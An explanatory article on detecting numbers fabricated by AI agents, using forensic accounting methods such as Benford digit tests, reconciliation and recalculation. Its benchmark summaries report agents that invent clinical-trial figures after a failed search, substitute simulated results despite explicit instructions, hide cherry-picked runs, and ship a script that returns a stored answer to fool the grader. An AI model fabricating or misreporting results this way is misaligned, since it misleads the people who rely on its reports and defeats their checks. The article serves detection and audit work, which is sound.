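# Detecting numbers fabricated by AI agents with forensic accounting techniques

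## Invented numbers in agent reports, and what an auditor can check

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as code, files and web services. Businesses and researchers now have agents run analyses and write up the results, and the people who read those reports rarely see the code or data behind the figures. Auditors are often in the same position. Forensic accounting, the branch of accounting that looks for fraud and error in financial records, has methods for deciding whether to believe a figure. They include testing digits, checking arithmetic, comparing figures with outside information, tracing them to source documents and recalculating them. An auditor can try all of these on an agent's report.

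*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) set agents 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do. One task called for a slide deck with a table comparing several drugs, including ASLAN Pharmaceuticals' eblasakimab, and footnotes citing the trials and data sources. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote in its log that it wanted a firmer source to avoid "leaning only on memory". It queried a database of company filings and got no results. It then wrote a script that put specific clinical-trial figures for the drug into the slides, without noting that the data was missing. A banker in a hurry would have had little reason to doubt them. The figures may be right, if the model remembered them from its training, but nothing in the run supports them.

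### Four kinds of bad number

The run records are the logs, result files and raw data that the work leaves behind. A *fabricated* number is a reported value that no measurement, record or calculation produced. A score that an agent computes from made-up data also counts as fabricated, since nobody took the measurements it summarises. So does a placeholder that the writer forgot to replace, although that is an honest mistake.

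Failing to find a number in an agent's files does not prove that the agent fabricated it, because the agent may have computed the value and never saved it. For this reason, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which compares numbers in agent-written science papers with the agents' own files, labels such cases only as "not found". *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 financial tasks from NashNova Research, uses a stricter rule and counts a claim as hallucinated only if it is absent from the agent's trace and outside evidence refutes it. Under that rule, the drug figures would not count as hallucinated if they happened to match the published trial.

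An *altered* number is a real value that a person or agent changed before reporting it, so the report doesn't match the records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an agent that reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs show 320. Accidentally swapping two digits produces the same kind of mismatch. Ordinary rounding does not count as alteration, provided the original value rounds to the reported one.

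A *misattributed* number is a real value that the report gives for the wrong experiment, metric, period or run. One agent reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 for the gates in a quantum circuit, but the only 1.57 in its files was the duration of a processing step in seconds. A more common example is a number copied from the wrong row of a table. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they labelled were misattributed.

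A *selectively reported* number is true and correctly labelled, but the report leaves out other results that would change how a reader interprets it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from Owen's InnovationEval (2026) in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Without this out-of-scope selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Someone can also report selectively by accident, by overlooking a folder of results.

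These definitions concern how a number relates to the records, which an auditor can often establish. They don't require intent or specify how the number came to be wrong. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges the accounts of agents tested under pressure against the execution record, and does not count a failure as deception if the agent disclosed it. To argue that an error was more than a slip, an auditor needs evidence beyond the number itself. Slips should fall in both directions, so a run of errors that all favour the headline result needs another explanation. The banking agent's log is stronger evidence, because it shows that the agent noted the missing source before it filled the cells.

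### How common the problem is

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a coding agent's results rested on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment in eight of ten tasks. Later papers often cite this figure as about 80%, but it applies only to the experiment stage. The full benchmark has 201 open-ended research tasks, collected from workshops at three machine-learning conferences, and divides the work into four stages: finding an idea, writing a proposal, running experiments and writing the paper. For the experiment stage, the researchers picked ten tasks by hand and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two language models judged the work using a written rubric, with access to the code and logs.

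In the case that Chen and colleagues examine, the logs show that the agent could not get its experiment to run, so it generated simulated results and carried on. Runtime errors and missing software often led to the same behaviour, which persisted even when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

Ten tasks is a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten is 44% to 97%, and the researchers chose the tasks for their suitability, not at random. The count also combines invented results with results computed on stand-in data, which an agent could have disclosed. Still, a second analysis in the same paper gives some support. Human annotators checked the judges' findings on two research systems, and faked experimental results appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for each system.

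The best of the newer models invent results less often. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs, in which eight combinations of a model and its agent software each attempted the same 100 research tasks. An AI judge compared every report with the code, logs and data from its run. It found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Other faults remained common across all the models. In 60.5% of the runs the report contained claims that could not be traced to the work, and in 78.1% it overclaimed while concealing negative results. Both percentages include claims made in words as well as numbers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write 135 papers on open scientific problems. An integrity check failed 114 of them, and 85 of those contained numbers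 that contradicted the recorded evidence.

There is less evidence on business work. Lau and colleagues classified the failures of nine models on their banking tasks and attributed between 10.5% and 25.3% of each model's failures to missing or fabricated grounds. Because these are percentages of failures, they don't show how many reports contain invented numbers. The method also records only the earliest clear mistake in each failing run, so it misses figures that an agent invented after some other error.

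Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) come closer to an audit in *NumTrace*. They gave 540 questions about US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For each number, they checked whether its digits and arithmetic matched the source, and separately whether it referred to the right company, item, period and unit. The digits matched in 95% to 99% of the claims they could score. But in 5.3% to 14.9% of the claims, depending on the agent, the digits matched and the number referred to the wrong company, item, period or unit. For example, when asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

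Some of these errors stem from the set-up, in which the agents used a fixed search procedure that often failed to retrieve everything a question needed. The failure count also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. An answer about a filing is also much smaller than a set of accounts. None of these studies planted false figures in complete company accounts and then measured how many an auditor would find, so applying any detection rate from research papers to business reporting is an extrapolation.

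### What the auditor can see

An auditor's level of access determines which of these faults they can catch. The four levels are the report alone, the report with its run records, the ability to rerun the work, and the model's internals.

With the report alone, an auditor can apply digit tests, which compare the frequencies of first or last digits with the pattern that sound data of that type should follow. The auditor can also check the arithmetic, including whether totals add up, percentages match their counts and a quantity keeps the same value throughout. One deck in the banking test gave revenue for the past twelve months as $189.5 billion in one place and $201.0 billion in another. Analytical review compares a reported figure with an expectation based on independent information. A human reviewer for Chen and colleagues did this, without using the term, by objecting that random sampling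 should score close to 0.5 where the paper gave 0.65.

With run records, an auditor can trace a reported number back to the record that should support it. The auditor can also do a reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of figures that should agree and explaining every difference. These checks can catch many more faults than reading alone. In MLR-Bench, the AI judges had the code and caught more invented results than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers. Fei and colleagues compared their judge, which could open all the files, with a model that read only the transcript of the run. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge with the files found 80.7% of the faults the experts had marked, while the transcript-only model found 63.5%. Part of that gap may come from the detailed rubric that only the judge with the files received.

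An auditor who can rerun the work can recalculate a number from the underlying data. When checking every number would take too long, the auditor can trace or recalculate a sample. Recalculation has to start from the data, because repeating the agent's own script may prove nothing. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, the script returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only if a switch was turned on. The grader never turned it on, and anyone who reran the script the same way would have got the same number.

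An auditor with access to the model's internals can use probes, which have no equivalent in traditional auditing. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property such as falsehood from the model's activations, the values inside the network as it processes text. This access requires either a model with open weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

### Reading a test's error rates

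All of these procedures make mistakes, and four measures describe how well they perform. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad numbers or reports that a test flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound ones that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged numbers or reports that are bad. Some detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often evaluate them by the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

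Precision depends on both the test and how common bad reports are. For example, an auditor might check 1,000 reports, of which 5% are bad, using a test that catches 90% of the bad reports and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad reports | Sound reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test finds 45 of the 50 bad reports and wrongly flags about 48 sound ones, so its precision is 45/92.5, or 49%. An accusation on the strength of a flag alone would be wrong slightly more often than right. A report that passes is a much safer bet, since only 5 of about 908 are bad. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of bad reports,

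precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same test's precision would vary widely across the agents that Fei and colleagues studied. It would be 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, which invented results in 3% of its reports, and 91% for Qwen3.7-Max, which did so in 36%. So as models invent results less often, a flag from an unchanged test becomes weaker evidence that a report contains them.

AUROC does not show any of this because it does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. Half of the flags from the test in the example are wrong, even though its AUROC is 0.925 (counting ties as half), which sounds excellent.

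One remedy is to run a second check on whatever a quick first test flags. If the two checks have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, about 41 bad reports and 2 sound ones remain flagged. Precision rises to 94%, but overall detection falls to 81%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Both tests may flag a sound but unusual table for the same reason, and then the second adds little.

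An auditor also needs to know whether an error rate applies to whole reports or to single numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 14,577 numerical claims in 99 agent-written papers, an average of about 147 per paper. A test that wrongly flags 5% of sound numbers would raise about seven false alarms in a paper of that length, even if every number in it were sound. If the errors were independent, fewer than one such paper in a thousand would have no flags.

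## First-digit and last-digit tests

An auditor can run digit tests using only the report itself. The tests apply to a whole set of numbers, so their results can justify a closer look at a table or ledger but can't show that any particular figure is wrong.

### The first-digit law

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the first pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the later ones. People apparently looked up numbers starting with 1 more often than numbers starting with 9. The physicist Frank Benford made the same observation in 1938 and tested it on 20 lists containing 20,229 numbers. In *Digital Analysis and the Reduction of Auditor Litigation Risk* (1996), the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini argued that auditors could use the pattern to look for fraud.

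In data that follow Benford's law, also called the first-digit law, the leading digit is *d* with probability log10(1 + 1/*d*). The leading digit is the first nonzero digit, so it is 4 in both 0.047 and 4,700.

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth produces this pattern. A company whose sales grow by 10% a year takes about 24 years to go from $1 million to $10 million. It spends 7.3 of those years going from $1 million to $2 million, but only 1.1 going from $9 million to $10 million. Its sales therefore start with 1 about 30% of the time, and the same proportion holds as they grow from $10 million to $100 million.

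The leading digit of a number depends only on the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm. Numbers from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 200 all have fractional parts between 0 and 0.301. Numbers starting with 9 have fractional parts between 0.954 and 1. If a data set spans several orders of magnitude without bunching, the fractional parts fall almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of numbers starting with each digit is about equal to the width of that digit's interval. Numbers that all lie in one narrow range need not follow this pattern.

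Multiplication has a similar effect, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and each extra factor spreads the sum more evenly. Nigrini cites a 1994 proof by Boyle that repeatedly multiplying or dividing random quantities brings their digits closer to Benford's law. Many business figures are products, such as a quantity times a price times an exchange rate. The mathematician Theodore Hill writes in *The Difficulty of Faking Data* that pooled samples from many unrelated distributions also approach the law, which helps explain why Benford found it in the numbers printed in newspapers.

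Hill also points out that no other pattern of leading digits stays the same when the units change. If every number in a list is doubled, those that started with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 will start with 1. Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with one of those five digits, and 30.1% start with 1, so doubling leaves the share of 1s unchanged. If all nine digits were equally common, 56% of the doubled numbers would start with 1.

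Many of the numbers in an agent's report do not meet these conditions. Percentages often stay within a narrow range, and accuracies between 70% and 95% can only start with 7, 8 or 9. Assigned numbers, such as invoice numbers, years and random seeds, reflect someone's numbering scheme. Sellers set prices just below round numbers, at $9.99 or $19.95. Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood observe in *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* that the average of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can never start with 6 or more, but they expect the standard deviations of such ratings to follow the law. That seems optimistic, because a standard deviation on a five-point scale can hardly exceed 2 and usually falls between 0.5 and 1.5.

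### Measuring the departure

The usual test statistic is Pearson's chi-square. If *n* is the number of values, *p* the observed share of a digit and *b* its share under the law, then

chi-square = *n* × the sum over the nine digits of (*p* − *b*)² / *b*.

The shares of the nine first digits must add up to 1, so the chi-squared test has 8 degrees of freedom. If the data follow Benford's law, the chi-squared statistic averages 8 and exceeds 15.51 in 5% of samples.

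Auditors also use the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between observed and expected shares:

MAD = (1/9) × the sum over the nine digits of |*p* − *b*|.

*How Much Is Too Much?* (Cano-Rodríguez, 2025) lists the cut-offs for the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from Nigrini's 2012 textbook. A MAD below 0.006 means close conformity, 0.006 to 0.012 acceptable conformity, 0.012 to 0.015 marginally acceptable conformity, and anything above 0.015 nonconformity. Nigrini based these values on experience with many data sets, and they do not depend on how many numbers the auditor has.

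Suppose that an auditor collects 100 suitable numbers from a report and counts their leading digits.

| Leading digit | Expected count | Observed count | Difference | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 36 | +5.9 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 14 | −3.6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 13 | +3.3 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 6 | −1.9 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 7 | +0.3 | 0.01 |
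| 7 | 5.8 | 3 | −2.8 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 6 | +0.9 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 3 | −1.6 | 0.54 |

The contributions add up to a chi-square of 5.6, well below 15.51, so this test gives no cause for suspicion. The absolute differences add up to 20.8. Dividing by 9 and then by 100 gives a MAD of 0.023, which counts as nonconformity under Nigrini's cut-offs.

### The problem of sample size

The chi-square test gives the right result here, because a MAD of 0.023 is ordinary for 100 sound numbers. Small samples never match their expected shares exactly, and every chance difference adds to the MAD. Cerqueti and Lupi (2022), in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*, derived a formula for the average MAD in large samples that follow the law. It gives about 0.235/√*n*, or 0.0235 for 100 numbers. Cano-Rodríguez got the same figure by simulating 100,000 samples of that size, each with only 1% contamination.

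By the same approximation, about nine in ten sound samples of 100 numbers exceed the MAD cut-off of 0.015, as do about three in four samples of 150. The average MAD for sound samples falls to 0.015 only when they contain about 245 numbers. Nigrini recommended the MAD because he believed the number of records does not affect it, but with fixed cut-offs the test rejects too many small samples and too few large ones.

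Barney and Schulzke, in *Moderating "Cry Wolf" Events with Excess MAD in Benford's Law Research*, proposed correcting the MAD by subtracting the average that chance alone would produce. In the worked example, this "excess MAD" is slightly below zero. Cerqueti and Lupi turned the excess into a formal test, which a set of 100 numbers would fail at the 5% level if its MAD were above about 0.034.

Large samples cause the opposite problem for significance tests. One set of 19,451 intervals between earthquakes has a MAD of 0.0048, which counts as close conformity, but a chi-square of 53. With that many values, the test detects departures too small to matter. Cerqueti and Lupi recommend working out how large a departure the data support. In their example, a test of whether an average differs from zero gives the same p-value of 0.023 in samples of 100 and 1,000. If the true average were 0.2, the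 smaller sample would have given a weaker result than it did 84% of the time, and the larger one 12% of the time. The smaller sample is therefore much better evidence that the average exceeds 0.2.

Cano-Rodríguez's *equivalent contamination proportion* (ECP) expresses the size of a departure as a share of bad data. It imagines a data set of the same size that follows the law, and replaces a fraction *f* of it with numbers whose leading digits are all equally likely. The ECP is the value of *f* at which the average test statistic of this imaginary set equals the statistic the auditor observed. For chi-square, the average is approximately

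0.4017(*n* − 1)*f*² + 3.6153*f* + 8,

so the auditor only has to solve a quadratic equation. A chi-square of 14 from 100 numbers is not significant, but it corresponds to an ECP of 35%. A chi-square of 18 from 5,000 numbers is significant, and its ECP is only 7%.

The same formula shows how large a share of the numbers must be fabricated before a chi-square test is likely to flag the set. The last column of this table gives the share of replaced numbers at which the average statistic reaches 15.51. At that share, the test would flag about half of such sets.

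| Numbers in the set | Average MAD if all are sound | Share replaced for an average chi-square of 15.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0235 | 39% |
| 150 | 0.0192 | 33% |
| 500 | 0.0105 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 0.0033 | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

The ECP solves part of the problem because its average does not drift with sample size, so it is useful for comparing data sets. But the estimate from a single small sample is still very noisy. About a quarter of sound samples of 100 numbers have a chi-square above 10, which corresponds to an ECP of at least 18%, and 8% of all such samples would have an ECP of 35% or more. Cano-Rodríguez presents the measure as a complement to significance tests, not as a test itself. An auditor who read "35% contamination" as the estimated share of made-up figures could easily accuse an honest author.

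It also depends on the assumption that sound data would follow the law. Cano-Rodríguez applied it to US counties' reports of COVID-19 deaths, in which other researchers had seen signs of political manipulation. The ECP was 100% for the full set of 69,287 figures. Since near-total fabrication is implausible, Cano-Rodríguez suggests that death counts in thinly populated counties cover too narrow a range to follow the law.

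Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen reported in 2015 that 86% of annual company statements passed a test of the first-digit law. Cano-Rodríguez points out that the average statement had only 125 line items, too few for the test to detect moderate departures, and calculates an average ECP of 35%. Passing the test was therefore weak evidence that the statements followed the law. The high ECP is also weak evidence of manipulation, because a balance sheet is full of subtotals and related items that may not follow the law closely even without manipulation.

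### Real and false insulin figures

Eric Poehlman, a researcher at the University of Vermont, pleaded guilty to fabricating more than a decade of federally funded research data. The case is unusual because both the correct and the falsified figures survive. *Identifying falsified clinical data* (Lee and Judge, 2008) tests the leading digits of both against Benford's law, using 142 correct and 136 falsified observations of how patients' insulin levels changed over six years.

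| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-digit law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Correct data | 31.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 4.2% | 7.8% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Falsified data | 25.5% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 13.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The falsified data have too few 2s and far too many 5s and 6s. Lee and Judge report a chi-square of 4.84 for the correct data and 17.81 for the falsified data, against a 5% critical value of 15.51. Recalculating from the digit shares they print gives about 10 and 46 instead. The correct data still pass and the falsified data still fail, with a wider gap between them.

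The MAD cut-off would have misled an auditor here, because the correct data fail it (0.023) as well as the falsified data (0.045). The ECP separates the two sets better. It is about 80% for the falsified data and 16% for the correct data, so data can have a nonzero ECP without any tampering.

The excess of 5s appears in both sets, which suggests that insulin changes have a digit pattern of their own. If the auditor compares the two sets with each other as independent samples, instead of comparing each with the first-digit law, chi-square is only about 13.6, which is not statistically significant. Much of the result's apparent strength therefore depends on assuming that these measurements should follow that law. The second digits did not distinguish the two sets. Lee and Judge could not obtain data from other cases, and one success in a case of known fraud is not enough to estimate a detection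 rate.

### Last digits

In precise measurements, the last digits from 0 to 9 should be about equally common. The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, gives an example in *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*. A machine measuring a sample's radioactivity might record 5179, then 5118 and 5134 on repeat counts. The counts vary by chance by far more than ten units, so the last digit is close to random. Someone inventing a count must choose the leading digits carefully, because they determine the result, but gives little thought to the last one.

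People are bad at producing random digits even when they try. In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) had volunteers make up lottery numbers. Among the 8,280 digits the volunteers chose, 1 was the most common and 5 the least common. Language models may or may not have similar habits.

The test uses the same chi-square formula with an expected share of 10% for each of the ten digits. It has 9 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 16.92.

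In *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, Pitt and Hill applied it to about ten years of records from one laboratory. Staff counted cells with an electronic counter and copied the numbers from its display by hand. One worker's numbers looked different from everyone else's.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
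| One worker | 472 | 612 | 730 | 416 | 335 | 725 | 362 | 422 | 370 | 711 | 5,155 |
| Colleagues | 261 | 311 | 295 | 259 | 318 | 290 | 298 | 283 | 331 | 296 | 2,942 |

Chi-square is 456 for the worker. For the colleagues it is 16.0, just under the critical value. The last two digits were the same, as in 577 or 1,844, in 12.3% of the worker's counts and 9.9% of the colleagues', compared with the 10% expected by chance. Pitt and Hill concluded that the worker had not obtained the data in the same way as the colleagues.

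The comparison data make this case much stronger than the insulin one. Pitt and Hill simulated counts of the right size to check that each last digit appeared about equally often, and they tested the colleagues' counts and data from two outside laboratories that used the same kind of machine. ORI similarly compared real and fabricated radioactivity counts from one notebook. Investigators already knew which counts were fabricated because the researcher had never cut out some of the samples that the counter was supposed to have measured. Only the fabricated counts had unevenly distributed last digits.

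Rounding can make honest data fail a last-digit test. In *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, Walter and Richards measured the distances on a map from Brady, Texas, to 50 points on the state border, and invented a second table of distances. When they recorded the real distances to the nearest 1/64 inch, both tables passed the test. When they recorded the real distances to the nearest quarter inch, the real table failed with a chi-square of 89.6, because only four final digits could occur.

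Converting units can also change the result. When inches were converted to kilometres with one map scale, the real distances had a chi-square of 10.8. A slightly different scale raised it to 21.2, above the critical value. The invented distances passed with both scales. With only fifty numbers, the real distances may have failed by chance, but an arbitrary choice of scale still changed the result.

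Agents' reports contain many numbers of this kind. If an agent tests a model on 200 questions, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, so if the report gives one decimal place, the last digit can only be 0 or 5. Software that prints 0.850 as 0.85 removes a final zero. A common rounding rule sends exact halves to the nearest even digit, which Walter and Richards say can make even final digits about 20% more common than odd ones. An auditor needs to know how the software measured, rounded and printed each number before treating an uneven pattern as suspicious.

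### One report or a whole ledger

The agent-written science papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined contained about 147 numerical claims each. Many of the numbers in such a paper are accuracies, percentages, settings and dates, which an auditor should leave out of a first-digit test. Even if all 150 numbers in a report were suitable, the test would probably miss one invented table of 20 results. If the table's leading digits were evenly distributed, Cano-Rodríguez's formula implies that the average chi-square would rise from 8 to about 9.5, far below the 15.51 threshold.

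Repeated numbers cause more false alarms. A paper often gives the same result in the abstract, the text and a table, but the chi-square test assumes independent values. Counting every number twice doubles the statistic. For sound data, the statistic would then average 16, and the test would flag the data about half the time. The auditor therefore has to remove repeats first, which makes the sample even smaller.

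Last-digit tests can work better on a short list if the numbers are precise enough. If 150 counts had a skew as strong as the laboratory worker's, chi-square would average about 22, above the critical value of 16.92. But few reports contain 150 unrounded measurements. In one of the cases Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had a script generate simulated results. The test can't catch this if the script's random-number generator produces evenly distributed final digits.

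The closest human parallel to testing single reports is a study by Horton and colleagues of the accounting professor James Hunton, who had 37 papers retracted over concerns about fabricated or misstated data. They compared the leading digits in those papers with the leading digits in other authors' papers from the same journals. A typical retracted paper contained about 280 such digits. The average MAD was 0.0221 for the retracted papers and 0.0148 for the others. Chance alone would produce an average close to 0.0148 in papers with about 280 leading digits.

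The averages differ clearly, but individual papers overlap a great deal. A threshold of 0.02 flags 51% of the retracted papers and 19% of the others. If 5% of papers were bad, only about 12% of the flagged papers would be bad. Horton and colleagues propose using the test to decide which authors to ask for their data, and these error rates are too high to justify any stronger use. The rates may not carry over to agents, whose invented numbers may have different digit patterns from Hunton's.

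First-digit tests suit ledgers much better. Nigrini wrote in 1996 that the main digit tests need more than 1,000 observations. An agent that keeps a company's books may record thousands of payments, ranging from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands. Hill recounts that the district attorney's office in Brooklyn ran Nigrini's program on 784 checks from seven companies and found 103 with amounts that did not fit the expected patterns. Prosecutors charged several bookkeepers and payroll clerks with theft.

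Digit tests need varied amounts, even in a large ledger. In *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, who work on customs fraud, suggest as a rule of thumb that a trader's number of different goods should be at least a fifth of its number of transactions. A company's ledger could similarly fail a digit test if thousands of its entries are the same monthly subscription fee. Comparing the agent's entries with those from when people kept the same books would show whether the pattern is new.

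Even with 10,000 entries, it would take about 430 invented amounts with evenly distributed leading digits to bring the average chi-square to the critical value, so a dozen false invoices would go unnoticed. Invented amounts that bunch together are easier to find. Auditors look for them by counting how often each first-two-digit combination, from 10 to 99, appears. In 10,000 entries, about 88 should start with 49. If an agent had split large purchases to stay under a $500 approval limit and added 40 payments of $490 to $499, the count would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the auditor would have about 128 payments to check against the invoices.

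## What numbers invented by language models look like

Digit tests can detect made-up figures because people who invent them overuse some digits and avoid others. Language models learn to write numbers from text in which most figures came from real counts, prices and measurements. The figures they invent may therefore pass digit tests that a person's would fail, but be flawed in other ways.

### Small digits in wrong answers

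In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) studied which digits models write when they get a number wrong. They first counted the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found that the frequencies closely followed Benford's law.

The researchers then gave models seven kinds of arithmetic problem: adding or subtracting, multiplying, dividing, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Each kind had more than 1,000 questions, chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 were equally common in the correct answers. A model with no bias should write each digit about 10% of the time. All six open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, wrote too many small digits. On the root problems, 21.6% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote were 1s.

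The bias was stronger in wrong answers. Shao and colleagues compared each one with the right answer and noted the first digit that differed. If the right number is 5240 and the model writes 5241, the first wrong digit is 1. They could do this only for the four models that write numbers one digit at a time. For Mistral-7B, the first wrong digits closely followed the first-digit law.

If models have the same bias when they invent figures, those figures may pass a first-digit test. But the study measured wrong answers to arithmetic, not invented data sets. Each question had one right answer, and the first wrong digit often came after several correct ones. The models tested were also much smaller than those that run most agents. The leading digit of an invented accuracy figure probably depends more on what readers would find believable than on the model's bias.

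The bias might show up in the last digits instead, but it would be hard to detect in one report. If a model ended 12% of its numbers with a 1 instead of 10%, that digit would add only 0.4 to the chi-square statistic for 100 numbers, which has a critical value of 16.92.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference for small digits to the last layers of the models, and mainly to the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. They scored how strongly each neuron in these networks promotes each digit. The correlation between a digit's total score and its frequency in the training text was 0.949.

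To test whether these neurons cause errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. Mistral-7B's share of 1s on the root problems fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Depending on the model and task, between 0.2% and 5.1% of all answers changed from wrong to right, but overall accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Switching off the neurons corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the root problems but lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, so it must have made even more right answers wrong. The neurons clearly affect how often a model writes 1. The evidence that they cause its wrong answers is weaker, and Shao and colleagues say that only experiments during training could show whether the training text causes the bias.

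### Random numbers

Models also pick some numbers more often than others. According to *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo most often picked 47 and 57 when asked for a random number, followed by 42 and 73, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the same numbers. The bias remained at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more varied.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on drawing numbers from known statistical distributions. A model passed if its numbers had a p-value above 0.01, which a sound random-number generator would achieve about 99% of the time. When the models wrote all the numbers in one list, the best model passed for 40% of the distributions and the median model for 7%. When they gave each number in a separate request, ten of the 11 failed for every distribution. An agent filling in a table is closer to writing one list.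 The faults in the lists became clear only past about 1,000 numbers, far more than a typical report contains.

An agent with a code tool can avoid most of these habits. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models sample poorly on their own and choose 42 too often, but that strong models do fairly well if they run code or work through the steps of a random-number generator. If an agent used a script to invent its numbers, an auditor is more likely to find the script in the run records than a pattern in the numbers.

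A model can get the broad shape of a data set right even without tools. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data* (2026) summarises a study in which invented figures for city sizes and web traffic came close to the real pattern of a few very large values and many small ones. An auditor might well use a first-digit test on such data, but the invented sets may understate the extremes. If invented ledgers do too, an auditor could compare the largest payments with those of earlier years.

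### An invented eye-surgery trial

In November 2023 the ophthalmologists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published an experiment in *JAMA Ophthalmology*. They had GPT-4, with a data-analysis tool, make up data for a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the data covered 160 men and 140 women and showed that one operation was better, as the researchers had requested. A real 2010 trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

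The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, to examine the data. They found patients whose names did not match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The patients' eye test results before and after surgery were uncorrelated, although patients with unusually bad sight before an operation might be expected to see somewhat worse than average after it.

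A blog post by the researcher Matthias Wjst, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, lists further faults in the same data. No values were missing, which is very unusual in a real trial. Some operations were dated to weekends, when hospitals rarely schedule non-urgent surgery. The second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed. Many patients were 17 years old, which alone would raise the share of ages ending in 7. This may be partly the same fault that Wilkinson and Lu saw.

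Wjst disagreed with them about the eye tests and did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the operation. A transplant replaces the damaged cornea, so the earlier measurement may predict little. Records from real patients who had the same surgery could show how strong the correlation normally is. Without them, an auditor can mistake a normal feature of the data for a sign of fabrication.

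Wilkinson told Hanson, in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, that every GPT-made data set he had examined so far was "pretty poor". In the same article, Taloni responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the group had used one simple prompt, and that a forger could find the faults and have the model correct them one by one.

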